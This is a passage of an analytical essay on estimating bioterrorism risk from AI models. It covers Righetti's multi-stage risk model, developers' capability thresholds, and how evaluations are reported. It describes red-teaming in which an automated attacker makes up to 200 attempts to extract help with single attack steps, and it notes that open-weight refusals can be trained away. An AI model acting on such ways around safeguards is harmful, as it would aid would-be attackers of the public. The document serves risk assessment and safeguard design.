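The estimates of the number of actors and the number of deaths are the best supported. Righetti estimated the number of actors from American degree statistics, allowing for older graduates with outdated skills and people who couldn't afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to the world. He based the number of deaths on records of natural epidemics, some going back to 1600.

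Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even PhD biologists would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online help. He knew of no public trial that had tested novices in the laboratory, since the Boston trial came later. So he relied instead on an earlier panel of 12 experts, a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and error rates in other technical work, such as surgery.

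He also considered how long attackers would persist. He estimated from past plots and the survey that about a third of those who put in a month's work would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. The median survey response gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year, so most successes would come from the few who kept going. To raise the overall rate much, an AI model would have to help people succeed within three to six months, before most of them gave up. An evaluator who gives novices a year could therefore find a large gain that few real attackers would persist long enough to get.

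Righetti estimated the chance of operational success by comparing several kinds of crime. In one database, 10 of 48 individuals who sought a biological agent obtained one. Only two of 32 plots to assassinate an American president injured the target, but 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. None of these is a close match. He arrived at about 20% for novices in general, then raised the figure because anyone who had mastered the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable. He gives the higher figure as 50% in the text, but as 26% in his tables, or 33% in the summary.

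The evidence on radicalisation is the weakest. He estimated about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year from past plots and about 0.1 from assassination attempts on presidents, which he used as a comparison, and he chose 0.03. An appendix gives an estimate of one in a billion for an average person, 30 times lower. If the rates in the table applied to everyone in the three groups, whether or not they could succeed, there would be about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, roughly two of them by people with no science degree. Intelligence agencies may be able to compare that figure with cases they have kept secret, but outsiders can't.

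Righetti bases his estimate for escalation partly on private conversations, and he withholds some of the reasoning because it is sensitive. He multiplies a 40% chance that a known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it and an 80% chance that it then spreads, which gives 16%, and rounds this up to 20%.

### Checking the totals

Righetti's main estimate is a 0.15% chance per year that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. The operational figures are success rates, as his detailed table shows, but they are mislabeled in the summary tables as the share of attackers who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped".

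With that correction, the rounded figures come close to the headline figure. For PhD biologists, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 people who could carry out the attack. At 0.3 attempts per million, they have a 0.6% chance per year of releasing a virus, and a fifth of that is 0.12%. Science graduates add about 0.03% and everyone else about 0.01%, bringing the total to 0.16%. PhD biologists therefore account for about three-quarters of the risk but fewer than one in a thousand of the actors.

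Two other totals match less well. The rounded figures imply 124,000 people who could carry out the attack, while Righetti reports 89,000 (23,000–405,000). Part of the difference comes from the laboratory success rate for people with no science degree, which is 0.1% in the summary but 0.05% in the detailed table. Using the lower rate reduces the total to 98,000. The rest is probably due to rounding and to his method. He drew values from the ranges 100,000 times, and the middle result of a simulation like this needn't equal the product of the central estimates.

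The gap in deaths matters more. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000 (146–35,000). The 2.5 million is an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards, while the 2,000 is the median of the simulated results. He calls the 2,000 "expected deaths", which normally means the average. If the results have the same skewed shape as most of his inputs, his published range implies an average of about 8,000 deaths a year. A government comparing the risk with the cost of preventing it would normally want that average, because rare catastrophes are a large part of what it is trying to prevent.

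### What AI adds

Righetti then supposes that AI crosses two capability levels, each defined by a test result. An "AI Lab Coach" would let an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus in a three-month randomised trial. An "AI Ops Coach" would help them write attack plans that a panel of judges scores 7 out of 9 on average, using the marking scheme from RAND's trial, in which teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

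If a model reached both levels and nobody added safeguards, he estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic would rise to about 1.0% (0.15–12.75%), or from one epidemic in about 670 years to roughly one a century. Median annual deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 (1,200–305,000). The rounded figures give 1.14%, slightly above the 1.05% in his table, but the increase is sevenfold either way.

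The trial result accounts for only about a third of that increase. Raising graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% takes the total from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that the same AI would make PhD biologists twice as likely to succeed and people with no science degree ten times as likely, which brings the total to 0.69%. He then doubles the rate at which graduates and other people make attempts, reasoning that more people would try if they expected to succeed, and the total reaches 1.14%.

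The last assumption is plausible, but no test of a model's biological knowledge can measure it. Without it, nearly half of the increase disappears. Righetti varies the figures for science graduates to show how strongly the two effects interact. If only their laboratory success rises, to 10%, deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their attempts rise, to one per million, deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, deaths exceed 100,000.

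Passing the planning test, by contrast, doesn't change the calculation. Righetti leaves operational success at 67% and 26% because he expects two effects to cancel out: AI would help people plan, but it would also bring less capable people through the laboratory stage, and they would be worse at the other stages. This assumption is reasonable for a model that passes both tests, but his result doesn't show how much the planning test contributes or what would happen if a model passed only one of them.

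He also considers a third level, at which AI helps identify a virus that could cause a pandemic. This raises the annual chance only to 1.3%, but median deaths rise to 52,000, mainly because he increases the average death toll of an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million.

### Why the range is so wide

Righetti attributes the wide range mainly to uncertainty about how often PhD biologists would attempt an attack and how many people an epidemic would kill. His ranges support this, because each of those parameters varies by a factor of 100, whereas laboratory success for PhD biologists varies by a factor of 10 and escalation by a factor of 4. If the parameters vary independently, attempt frequency and epidemic deaths account for about three-quarters of the spread in deaths caused by this group, measured on a logarithmic scale. Better tests of AI models would not reduce the uncertainty about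 either one.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of annual risk was 0.1% (0.01–1%) without the AI advance and 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) with it. Their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The abstract on GovAI's website gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion, so anyone quoting the result should check which version they are using.

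The estimates differed widely, which the medians don't show. For some parameters, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. The reviewers alone expected the risk to triple, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while Righetti expected it to rise sevenfold. Part of the difference arose because three reviewers thought it too speculative to assume that AI would motivate more people to try. If the number of people who try is left unchanged, Righetti's total falls to about 0.7%, close to the reviewers' 0.6%.

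Their agreement with him is also weaker support than it looks. They read his reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which could easily have pulled their answers towards his.

### Long chains and vivid stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for how a long list of conditions can make an event look too unlikely. When estimating each stage, people may forget to assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded, and they may be reluctant to give any uncertain stage a probability close to 100%. If an attack has eight stages and a skilled attacker has a 95% chance of passing each, the overall chance of success is 66%. An expert who never goes above 80% for any stage would put it at 17% at most, even though each estimate may look only slightly cautious.

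Righetti warned his reviewers about this and asked them to estimate the total as well as the parameters, so that their total could differ from the product of the parameters. His adjustment to operational success addresses the same problem. But it's hard to imagine the right group of people at each stage. One reviewer didn't know how to make operational success conditional on laboratory success because the two were so intertwined. Another worried about compounding errors and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

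Breaking up a question can also push an estimate too high. People struggle to tell one in a million from one in a hundred million, so a number that feels tiny may still be far too large. In the survey, some estimates for PhD biologists reached 100 attempts per million people per year. Combined with Righetti's other figures, that rate would mean two successful releases a year by this group alone. He judged some answers unreasonably high and gave more weight to historical comparisons.

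Vivid detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. A story about a bitter graduate student with a secret laboratory can seem more likely than "an epidemic caused by a lone attacker", although the student is only one of the people who might cause it. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. The error grows when an analyst adds up many scenarios. If someone lists 20 independent ways an attack might happen and gives each at least a 1% chance because less would seem dismissive, the chance that one or more will occur comes to at least 18%.

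Long chains therefore tend to lower an estimate, while long lists of scenarios tend to raise it. Righetti's model multiplies the parameters and then sums over three groups of attackers, so both errors could affect it, and we can't assume that they cancel.

### Asking for the total directly

If the product is so fragile, experts could instead estimate the total damage directly. One critic of SaferAI's cyberattack models asked why its modellers don't describe everything an AI model can do and ask experts how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could then allow for effects the cyberattack models omit. For example, attacks might multiply once they became profitable, and defenders might spend more on security as their losses grew.

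SaferAI's modellers replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to answer. With a broad question, two experts might give different answers because they were imagining different attacks. The modellers also referred to *Uncertain Judgments*, a textbook on eliciting probabilities, which cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that detailed questions produce better estimates. The modellers acknowledged that those studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model. They were also unsure whether better individual answers still produce a better overall estimate once a modeller combines them.

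The modellers added that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. The critic thought this was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and using only the modellers' formula hides that disagreement. This is a strong objection to presenting the product as the experts' view. The modellers' point about different scenarios is also sound, but they could address it by describing the scenario precisely and still asking experts for the total.

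The best argument for breaking up the question is that it shows where the risk comes from. In 1975, American nuclear regulators published a study of reactor accidents. Its probability estimates drew heavy criticism, but it found that apparently minor faults contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with faults of that kind. Righetti's model is useful in the same way, because it shows that nearly half of the increase depends on a guess about motivation, which a direct estimate of 1% would not have shown.

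However, experts who use the same structure can still disagree. Righetti notes that Bunn and Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions, as did Fouchier and Klotz on laboratory accidents.

### Comparing the two methods

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to forecast the annual risk directly, in the same survey that Righetti used for several of his parameters. Williams and colleagues published the study in 2025. The participants had not seen Righetti's estimates, and he says he had not seen their overall forecast when he made his own. Their median forecast was an annual risk of about 0.3%, rising to about 2% in the AI scenario closest to his.

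| Estimate of annual risk | Without the AI advance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's model | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Reviewers' final estimates | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's direct forecasts | 0.3% | About 2% |

The direct forecasts are about twice as high as Righetti's, as we would expect from the multiple-stage fallacy. But the survey also included laboratory accidents, while Righetti counted only deliberate attacks, and he suggests that this partly explains his lower figure. A twofold difference is also small compared with his range for the baseline, in which the highest figure is 70 times the lowest.

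The similarity between the two results is only weak evidence that either is right. The survey's participants made the direct forecasts and also supplied some of the inputs to Righetti's model, so any mistaken belief they shared could affect both results. The institute also recommended his five superforecasters because they had given high-quality answers in that survey.

Breaking up a question should help most when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The number of graduates and the size of past epidemics are easier to estimate because there are records of them. This is much less true of the number of people who would try to cause an epidemic. The model separates that uncertainty from the rest but doesn't reduce it.

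Future wet-lab trials could test the two methods more fairly, because forecasts could be checked against the results. Before a trial with harmless materials, the organisers could ask a random half of the forecasters what share of novices will complete the whole sequence. The other half would estimate the success rate for each task among people who had completed the earlier ones, and the organisers would multiply those estimates. Forecasts for the Boston trial were far too high, so either method has plenty of room to improve on them.

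This would test only the technical part, since no trial can measure how many people would attempt mass murder. To estimate the number of attempts, an evaluator can ask each expert for a total before showing them a model, then ask for the parameters, and have the expert explain any large difference between the total and the model's result. Righetti's instructions included a similar step, in which reviewers gave quick estimates before working through the evidence. Comparing those with their final answers would show how much the model changed each person's estimate, but not whether it made the estimate more accurate.

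## Using stage results to set thresholds, place safeguards and report

Estimates of annual risk vary too widely for a developer to base a release decision on them alone. Most developers instead use capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares these with thresholds based on computing power, on a numerical level of risk, and on whether a model would help someone carry out a defined attack. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A numerical risk limit addresses the danger directly but is hard to apply reliably. The Forum considers capability a workable compromise. But a capability threshold is usually written as a sentence, so a decision can depend on how someone interprets a single word.

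### How much of the chain each threshold covers

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording in the table comes from the Forum's brief and was current in May 2025. Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Deciding words | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | People with a basic relevant technical background | "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | Several stages, up to having the agent |
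| OpenAI Critical, first condition | Experts | "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Several stages, for a new agent |
| OpenAI Critical, alternative condition | Nobody: the model works with tools and equipment | "complete the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" | The whole of design and production, but not release |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | "create/obtain and deploy" | The whole chain, for a known type of weapon |
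| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | "end-to-end agent design and deployment" | The whole chain, for a new weapon |
| Google DeepMind uplift level | An actor with few resources | "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | Help with scientific protocols, judged by its effect on the whole attack |

None of these thresholds is based on a single stage. Only CB-2 lists stages, namely agent design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination, "as relevant". It doesn't mention acquiring materials, perhaps because the team it describes has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes.

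OpenAI's levels only cover creating a threat, so a model that only helped someone release an agent they already had would not meet the wording of High, however much harm it added. Anthropic's CB-1 also includes deploying the weapon. A developer with strong evidence about production and none about release would therefore know much more about whether its model meets OpenAI's threshold than about whether it meets Anthropic's.

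Google DeepMind's wording is closest to how a chain works, because the help can be narrow but counts only if it makes mass casualties much more likely. It is also the hardest to test, because the evaluator has to know how difficult all the other stages are. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions that September and added another tier in some domains in April 2026. The September version of its cyber threshold requires "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks, which is defined by abilities, without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

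### Small words that move a threshold

In 2025, Anthropic's threshold for novices covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so significant help with any one of these was enough. The 2026 version says "create/obtain and deploy". Read strictly, this requires help with both making and using the weapon. A looser reading would also count help with only the hardest stage, since that is still significant help with the whole attack. The Forum's summary of the industry consensus also uses "or", while Amazon's threshold uses "and".

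Anthropic's threshold for more capable groups has changed too. The 2025 version gave "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one way a model could cross it, so a large gain at one stage might have been enough. The current version requires a model to replace scarce specialists from design to deployment. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* traces the new definition to version 3.3, from May 2026, and notes that Anthropic calls it a clarification, not a change of substance. But a model that greatly sped up only the design stage would more plausibly cross the 2025 threshold than the current one.

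Most thresholds also don't specify how many people the AI model must help. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among the 20 million science graduates in Righetti's model, 0.01% would be 2,000 people. Righetti's "AI Lab Coach" level does specify how many more graduates must succeed.

The measured effect of a model also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, CB-2's is the best AI models of 2023, and Amazon's is whatever is publicly available now. Suppose 2% of novices could complete a stage with 2021 tools, 4% can with today's, and 5% can with a new model. The success rate with the new model is 2.5 times the 2021 rate but only 1.25 times the current one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can hide a dangerous rise in absolute ability,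 because each model looks like a small improvement on the last. A fixed baseline avoids this, but over time it leads evaluators to attribute to one model the help that every model provides.

### Ruling a level in or out

A threshold's wording also determines what evidence a developer needs. If the threshold requires help across the whole chain, an evaluator can show that a model hasn't crossed it by finding one necessary stage at which attackers would still fail even with the model's help. Showing that the model has crossed it takes evidence about every stage, and preferably about whether the stages work together. If help at any single stage is enough, one strong result shows that the model has crossed the threshold, but showing that it hasn't requires testing every stage.

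Using results from only one stage to rule out a whole-chain threshold is efficient but risky. The inference fails if the attacker has another way through that stage, or if the evaluator misjudged its difficulty, as the organisers of the Boston trial did with cloning.

The Forum recommends testing several likely bottlenecks and weighing the results together. Its list covers generating and assessing ideas, acquiring materials and equipment, design and formulation, release, and autonomous biological research. The list has no separate entry for growing an agent, although the item on formulation mentions troubleshooting. The Forum says nobody yet knows which combination of results shows that a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic says it can't specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will be decisive. Outsiders therefore know the thresholds and some of the test results, but not how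 the results determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### How test results have affected decisions

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections, called ASL-3. It had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for helping novices, but said it could no longer rule this out. One reason was how well people with Opus 4 had done in Anthropic's planning trial. Their scores made it hard to argue that the model added little, though they didn't show that anyone could complete an attack.

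Anthropic's judgement about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was firmer. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's thresholds, the company considered CB-1 "likely crossed" because the model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts a lot of time. The virology trial's results were less alarming, since every protocol still had critical failures. The two findings are compatible if CB-1 requires significant help rather than a finished weapon.

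The evidence still doesn't match CB-1 well. The threshold concerns people with basic technical training, but the time savings were for experts, and the trial's participants had PhD-level training. An answer that saves an expert a week may be useless to a novice who can't carry it out. Treating the threshold as crossed was the cautious choice, and it probably required little extra work, since Anthropic already had the ASL-3 protections in place.

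In the planning exercise with Claude Mythos 5, teams reported uplift at most stages but still left critical gaps. How to interpret these results depends on the wording of CB-2. The uplift would matter more if one much faster stage were enough to meet the threshold, but the gaps matter more under an "end-to-end" threshold.

OpenAI's evidence about GPT-6 Astra consists mainly of question scores, with no breakdown by stage. The tests for the High level compare the model with experts, so they can't show how many novices could create a threat with its help. The model fell short of OpenAI's preliminary thresholds on the prediction tests. Those tests are relevant to the first condition for the Critical level, which is whether a model can help an expert, but they provide little evidence on another condition, whether it could complete a full engineering cycle alone. The simulated laboratory workflow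 that Sequitur Research later ran with GPT-6.2 Astra comes closer to testing that condition.

A recent example of a developer acting on uncertainty comes from cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. It paused any internal work on the model that was not under stronger controls. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

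It is sensible for a developer to act when it can't rule out that a model has reached a capability level, but poor tests can then trigger a decision as easily as a dangerous model can. If a test is saturated, the developer can't rule much out and learns little about which stage has become easier. It should then add the safeguards and also replace the test.

### Beam and the comparison with existing models

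Reflection, an AI developer, applied a different standard in November 2026 to Beam, its first open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates the model's biological risk as "Limited". Under the company's safety framework, this means that Beam does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models". The rating therefore compares Beam with models people can already download, rather than assessing whether it could help a novice build a weapon.

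Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models. On questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam came first with 61%, but four other models scored at least 60%, and all 13 beat the expert reference score of 31%. Beam tied for third on the text-only virology questions and came eleventh on each of two agent tasks about obtaining DNA. A developer using an absolute threshold might have found the pathogen score worrying, but Reflection took it as evidence that Beam was much like its competitors.

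The comparison makes sense because withholding Beam would achieve little if an attacker can already download an equally capable model. But the baseline can rise with each release, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose every new model raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the previous one, and every developer calls that immaterial. After ten releases, the chance is about 2.6 times as high, and no developer has reported a material increase. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well would reveal the trend.

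Open weights also make a model's refusal rate weaker evidence of safety. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, the second-highest rate among the 13 models, but someone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing. Anterola and colleagues account for open weights in their risk model by multiplying expected harm by an exposure factor. They set it at 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights.

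Reflection also ran a planning trial with 20 people whose only scientific education came from school or a non-scientific degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6, but nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero, and one person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this, because it had no group working without AI. The many zeros suggest that neither model gave the typical participant much useful help in five hours, but the score of 56 is a reason for caution.

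### Scenarios built around one step

Reflection commissioned the security company Gray Swan to test whether Beam would give dangerous help under pressure. In each biological scenario, an automated attacker had up to 200 attempts to get Beam's help with one step, such as acquiring, growing, formulating or delivering an agent. An AI judge scored each answer against a rubric written for that scenario, and an answer needed 13 of 18 points to count as a success.

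Gray Swan reported both how often attempts succeeded and how many scenarios had at least one success. For biology and chemistry, attempts rarely succeeded, and fewer than half of the scenarios had any success. Evaluators need both figures because even a low success rate can produce a success in most scenarios if there are enough attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would produce at least one success in about 63% of scenarios.

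The number of scenarios is unclear. Reflection gives 50 for biology, but its counts by subject add up to 150. It also says that each scenario concerns one step, yet the counts for just eight of the 16 types of step add up to 164. Either some scenarios cover several steps or some of the numbers are wrong.

Scenarios of this kind are good for finding weak safeguards. A developer who learned that a model usually refused to help with delivery but often helped with formulation would know which safeguards to fix. Reflection doesn't publish success rates by step, so readers can't make that comparison. The scenarios are less useful for measuring capability, because a model can pass either by refusing or by not knowing the answer. If the model's weights are open, users can remove the refusals, so only the lack of knowledge is a lasting obstacle.

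They also don't measure what would happen across a whole chain. The automated attacker starts at the difficult step and already knows what to ask, whereas a real novice might fail earlier or misunderstand the problem. The scenarios involve dozens of different agents, so the answers don't form a single plan. If an attacker can get help in 40% of scenarios, someone stuck on one step has a 40% chance of getting what they need. Someone who needs help with five steps has about a 1% chance if the results are independent, but up to 40% if the same weakness in the model exposes all five.

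In tests by Irregular, another security company, Beam's average success rate on individual cyber tasks was between 43% and 60%, depending on the category, but it completed none of the end-to-end scenarios.

### Placing safeguards along the chain

If every stage is necessary, an AI developer or a DNA supplier can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. A safeguard can act on a different stage from the one where the model helps most. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of formulating an agent from 0.5 to 0.8, which multiplies the overall chance of success by 1.6. Checks that halve the chance of acquiring the agent would more than cancel that gain.

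The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards into five types. It also separates measures built into a model from those in the system around it and those elsewhere in society. The Forum says different safeguards should cover different parts of an attack, but it doesn't assign each type to stages. The third column below shows one way to do so.

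| Type of safeguard | Examples | Stages it can affect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting capability | Leaving dangerous material out of training data | Those that depend on knowledge, especially design and production | Useful biology is hard to separate from dangerous biology |
| Shaping behaviour | Training the model to refuse | Any stage at which the attacker asks for help | Further training can undo it |
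| Detection and intervention | Monitoring requests and answers | Any stage at which the attacker asks for help | False alarms block legitimate research |
| Access control | Identity checks, gradual release | All stages, by limiting who can use the model | Checks are imperfect and exclude some honest users |
| Support for wider defences | Screening DNA orders, checking customers, vetting staff, overseeing automated laboratories | Mainly acquisition and production | Participation and rules vary between suppliers and countries |

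The chain also helps a developer estimate how much legitimate work a safeguard will block. Many scientists grow cultures, so a strict filter on that subject would block a lot of harmless work. A strict filter on preparing an agent as a weapon would block less, because far fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask about it. Access control can reduce the disruption further, as when OpenAI offers the less restricted GPT-Rosalind-6 only to approved organisations. Monitoring an account over time may reveal someone moving from one stage to the next, a pattern that no single request would show.

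Measures outside the model matter most at the physical stages. The Frontier Model Forum describes DNA screening as a possible chokepoint because it comes between a design on a computer and physical material. AI developers don't control that step, but they can share information about threats with suppliers and help improve screening. Similarly, under its plan for CB-2, Anthropic would identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and send policymakers recommendations for early detection and response.

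The benefit of blocking a stage depends on attackers having no easy alternative. Suppose an attacker has a 0.3 chance of acquiring an agent through one supplier and an independent 0.2 chance by another route, or 0.44 overall. Screening that cuts the first chance by 90%, to 0.03, only halves the overall chance, to 0.22. In July 2025, the Forum noted that the law did not require suppliers to screen DNA orders and that some didn't.

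The same limit applies to safeguards on AI models. A model's refusal doesn't make a stage harder if the attacker can get the same answer from another model. The Forum expects safeguards on a single company's model to lose value as other developers build equally capable models without them. Anthropic says it separates what it promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry because the overall risk depends on many developers, and one company's restraint can't keep it low.

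Layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. Two filters that each miss 10% of dangerous requests will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same requests. Two filters on one model, which may have been trained on similar examples, are more likely to fail in the same cases than a filter and a supplier's identity check are.

### What developers leave out of their reports

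Readers can judge these decisions only if developers describe their tests properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover a test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the interpretation. Because the standard assesses only the reporting, a weak test can meet all 28 criteria if the developer describes it fully.

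*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met. No single test came close to that combined result. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

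None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. They included no example questions, no full account of how the evaluators had prompted the model, and no statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last omission matters most for a threshold, because a developer that hasn't specified such a result can explain away any score after seeing it.

The comparison also shows how a missing detail can change a reader's conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a single-answer version of SecureBio's virology test, VCT, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio ran the harder standard version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the reviewers added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched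 them on the others, although the human scores on one test came from a harder version of it.

### A checklist for reading an evaluation

McCaslin and colleagues designed their criteria for benchmarks, so the criteria don't cover trials with people, red-team exercises or how a developer combined results from different stages. A reader who wants to know what an evaluation shows about a whole attack needs a slightly different set of criteria. The table applies one to Reflection's planning trial.

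| Item | What to look for | Reflection's planning trial |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The attacker's skill and resources, the type of weapon, and whether the agent is known or new | A novice planning to make one known virus |
| Stages | Those tested, and those left out | Production on paper; no laboratory work, acquisition or release |
| Baseline | What people or models could do without this model | Another AI model; no group without AI |
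| Scoring rule | What earns marks, and whether one fatal error can ruin the score | 14 weighted pass-or-fail items for 80% of the score, and progress through the sequence for 20% |
| Combination | Whether the result is an average, a total or a probability, and how the developer calculated it | One total score, not a probability |
| Withheld material | What is missing, why, and whether anyone independent has seen it | Several key items, left out of the marking scheme for safety |

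The omitted stages deserve the most attention, because readers can easily assume that a stage the report doesn't mention is no cause for concern. A developer should say whether it left out a stage because the scenario doesn't need it, because testing it would be too dangerous, or because no test existed. An untested stage is reassuring only if other evidence shows that it would stop the attacker.

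A good scoring rule can still produce a misleading total. In Reflection's trial, a plan could lose its marks for progress through the sequence and still earn up to 80% from separate items. That score is reasonable for comparing two models, but the plan might not work at all. The designers also left some items out of the marking scheme for safety, so a plan could satisfy every item on it and still lack something essential.

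Developers have good reasons to withhold this kind of detail. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. For a test that follows a threat chain, the statement would be most useful if the body confirmed which stages the test covered, whether the marking scheme included every necessary step, and whether the developer's conclusion followed from the results. The body could confirm this without revealing any of the test questions.
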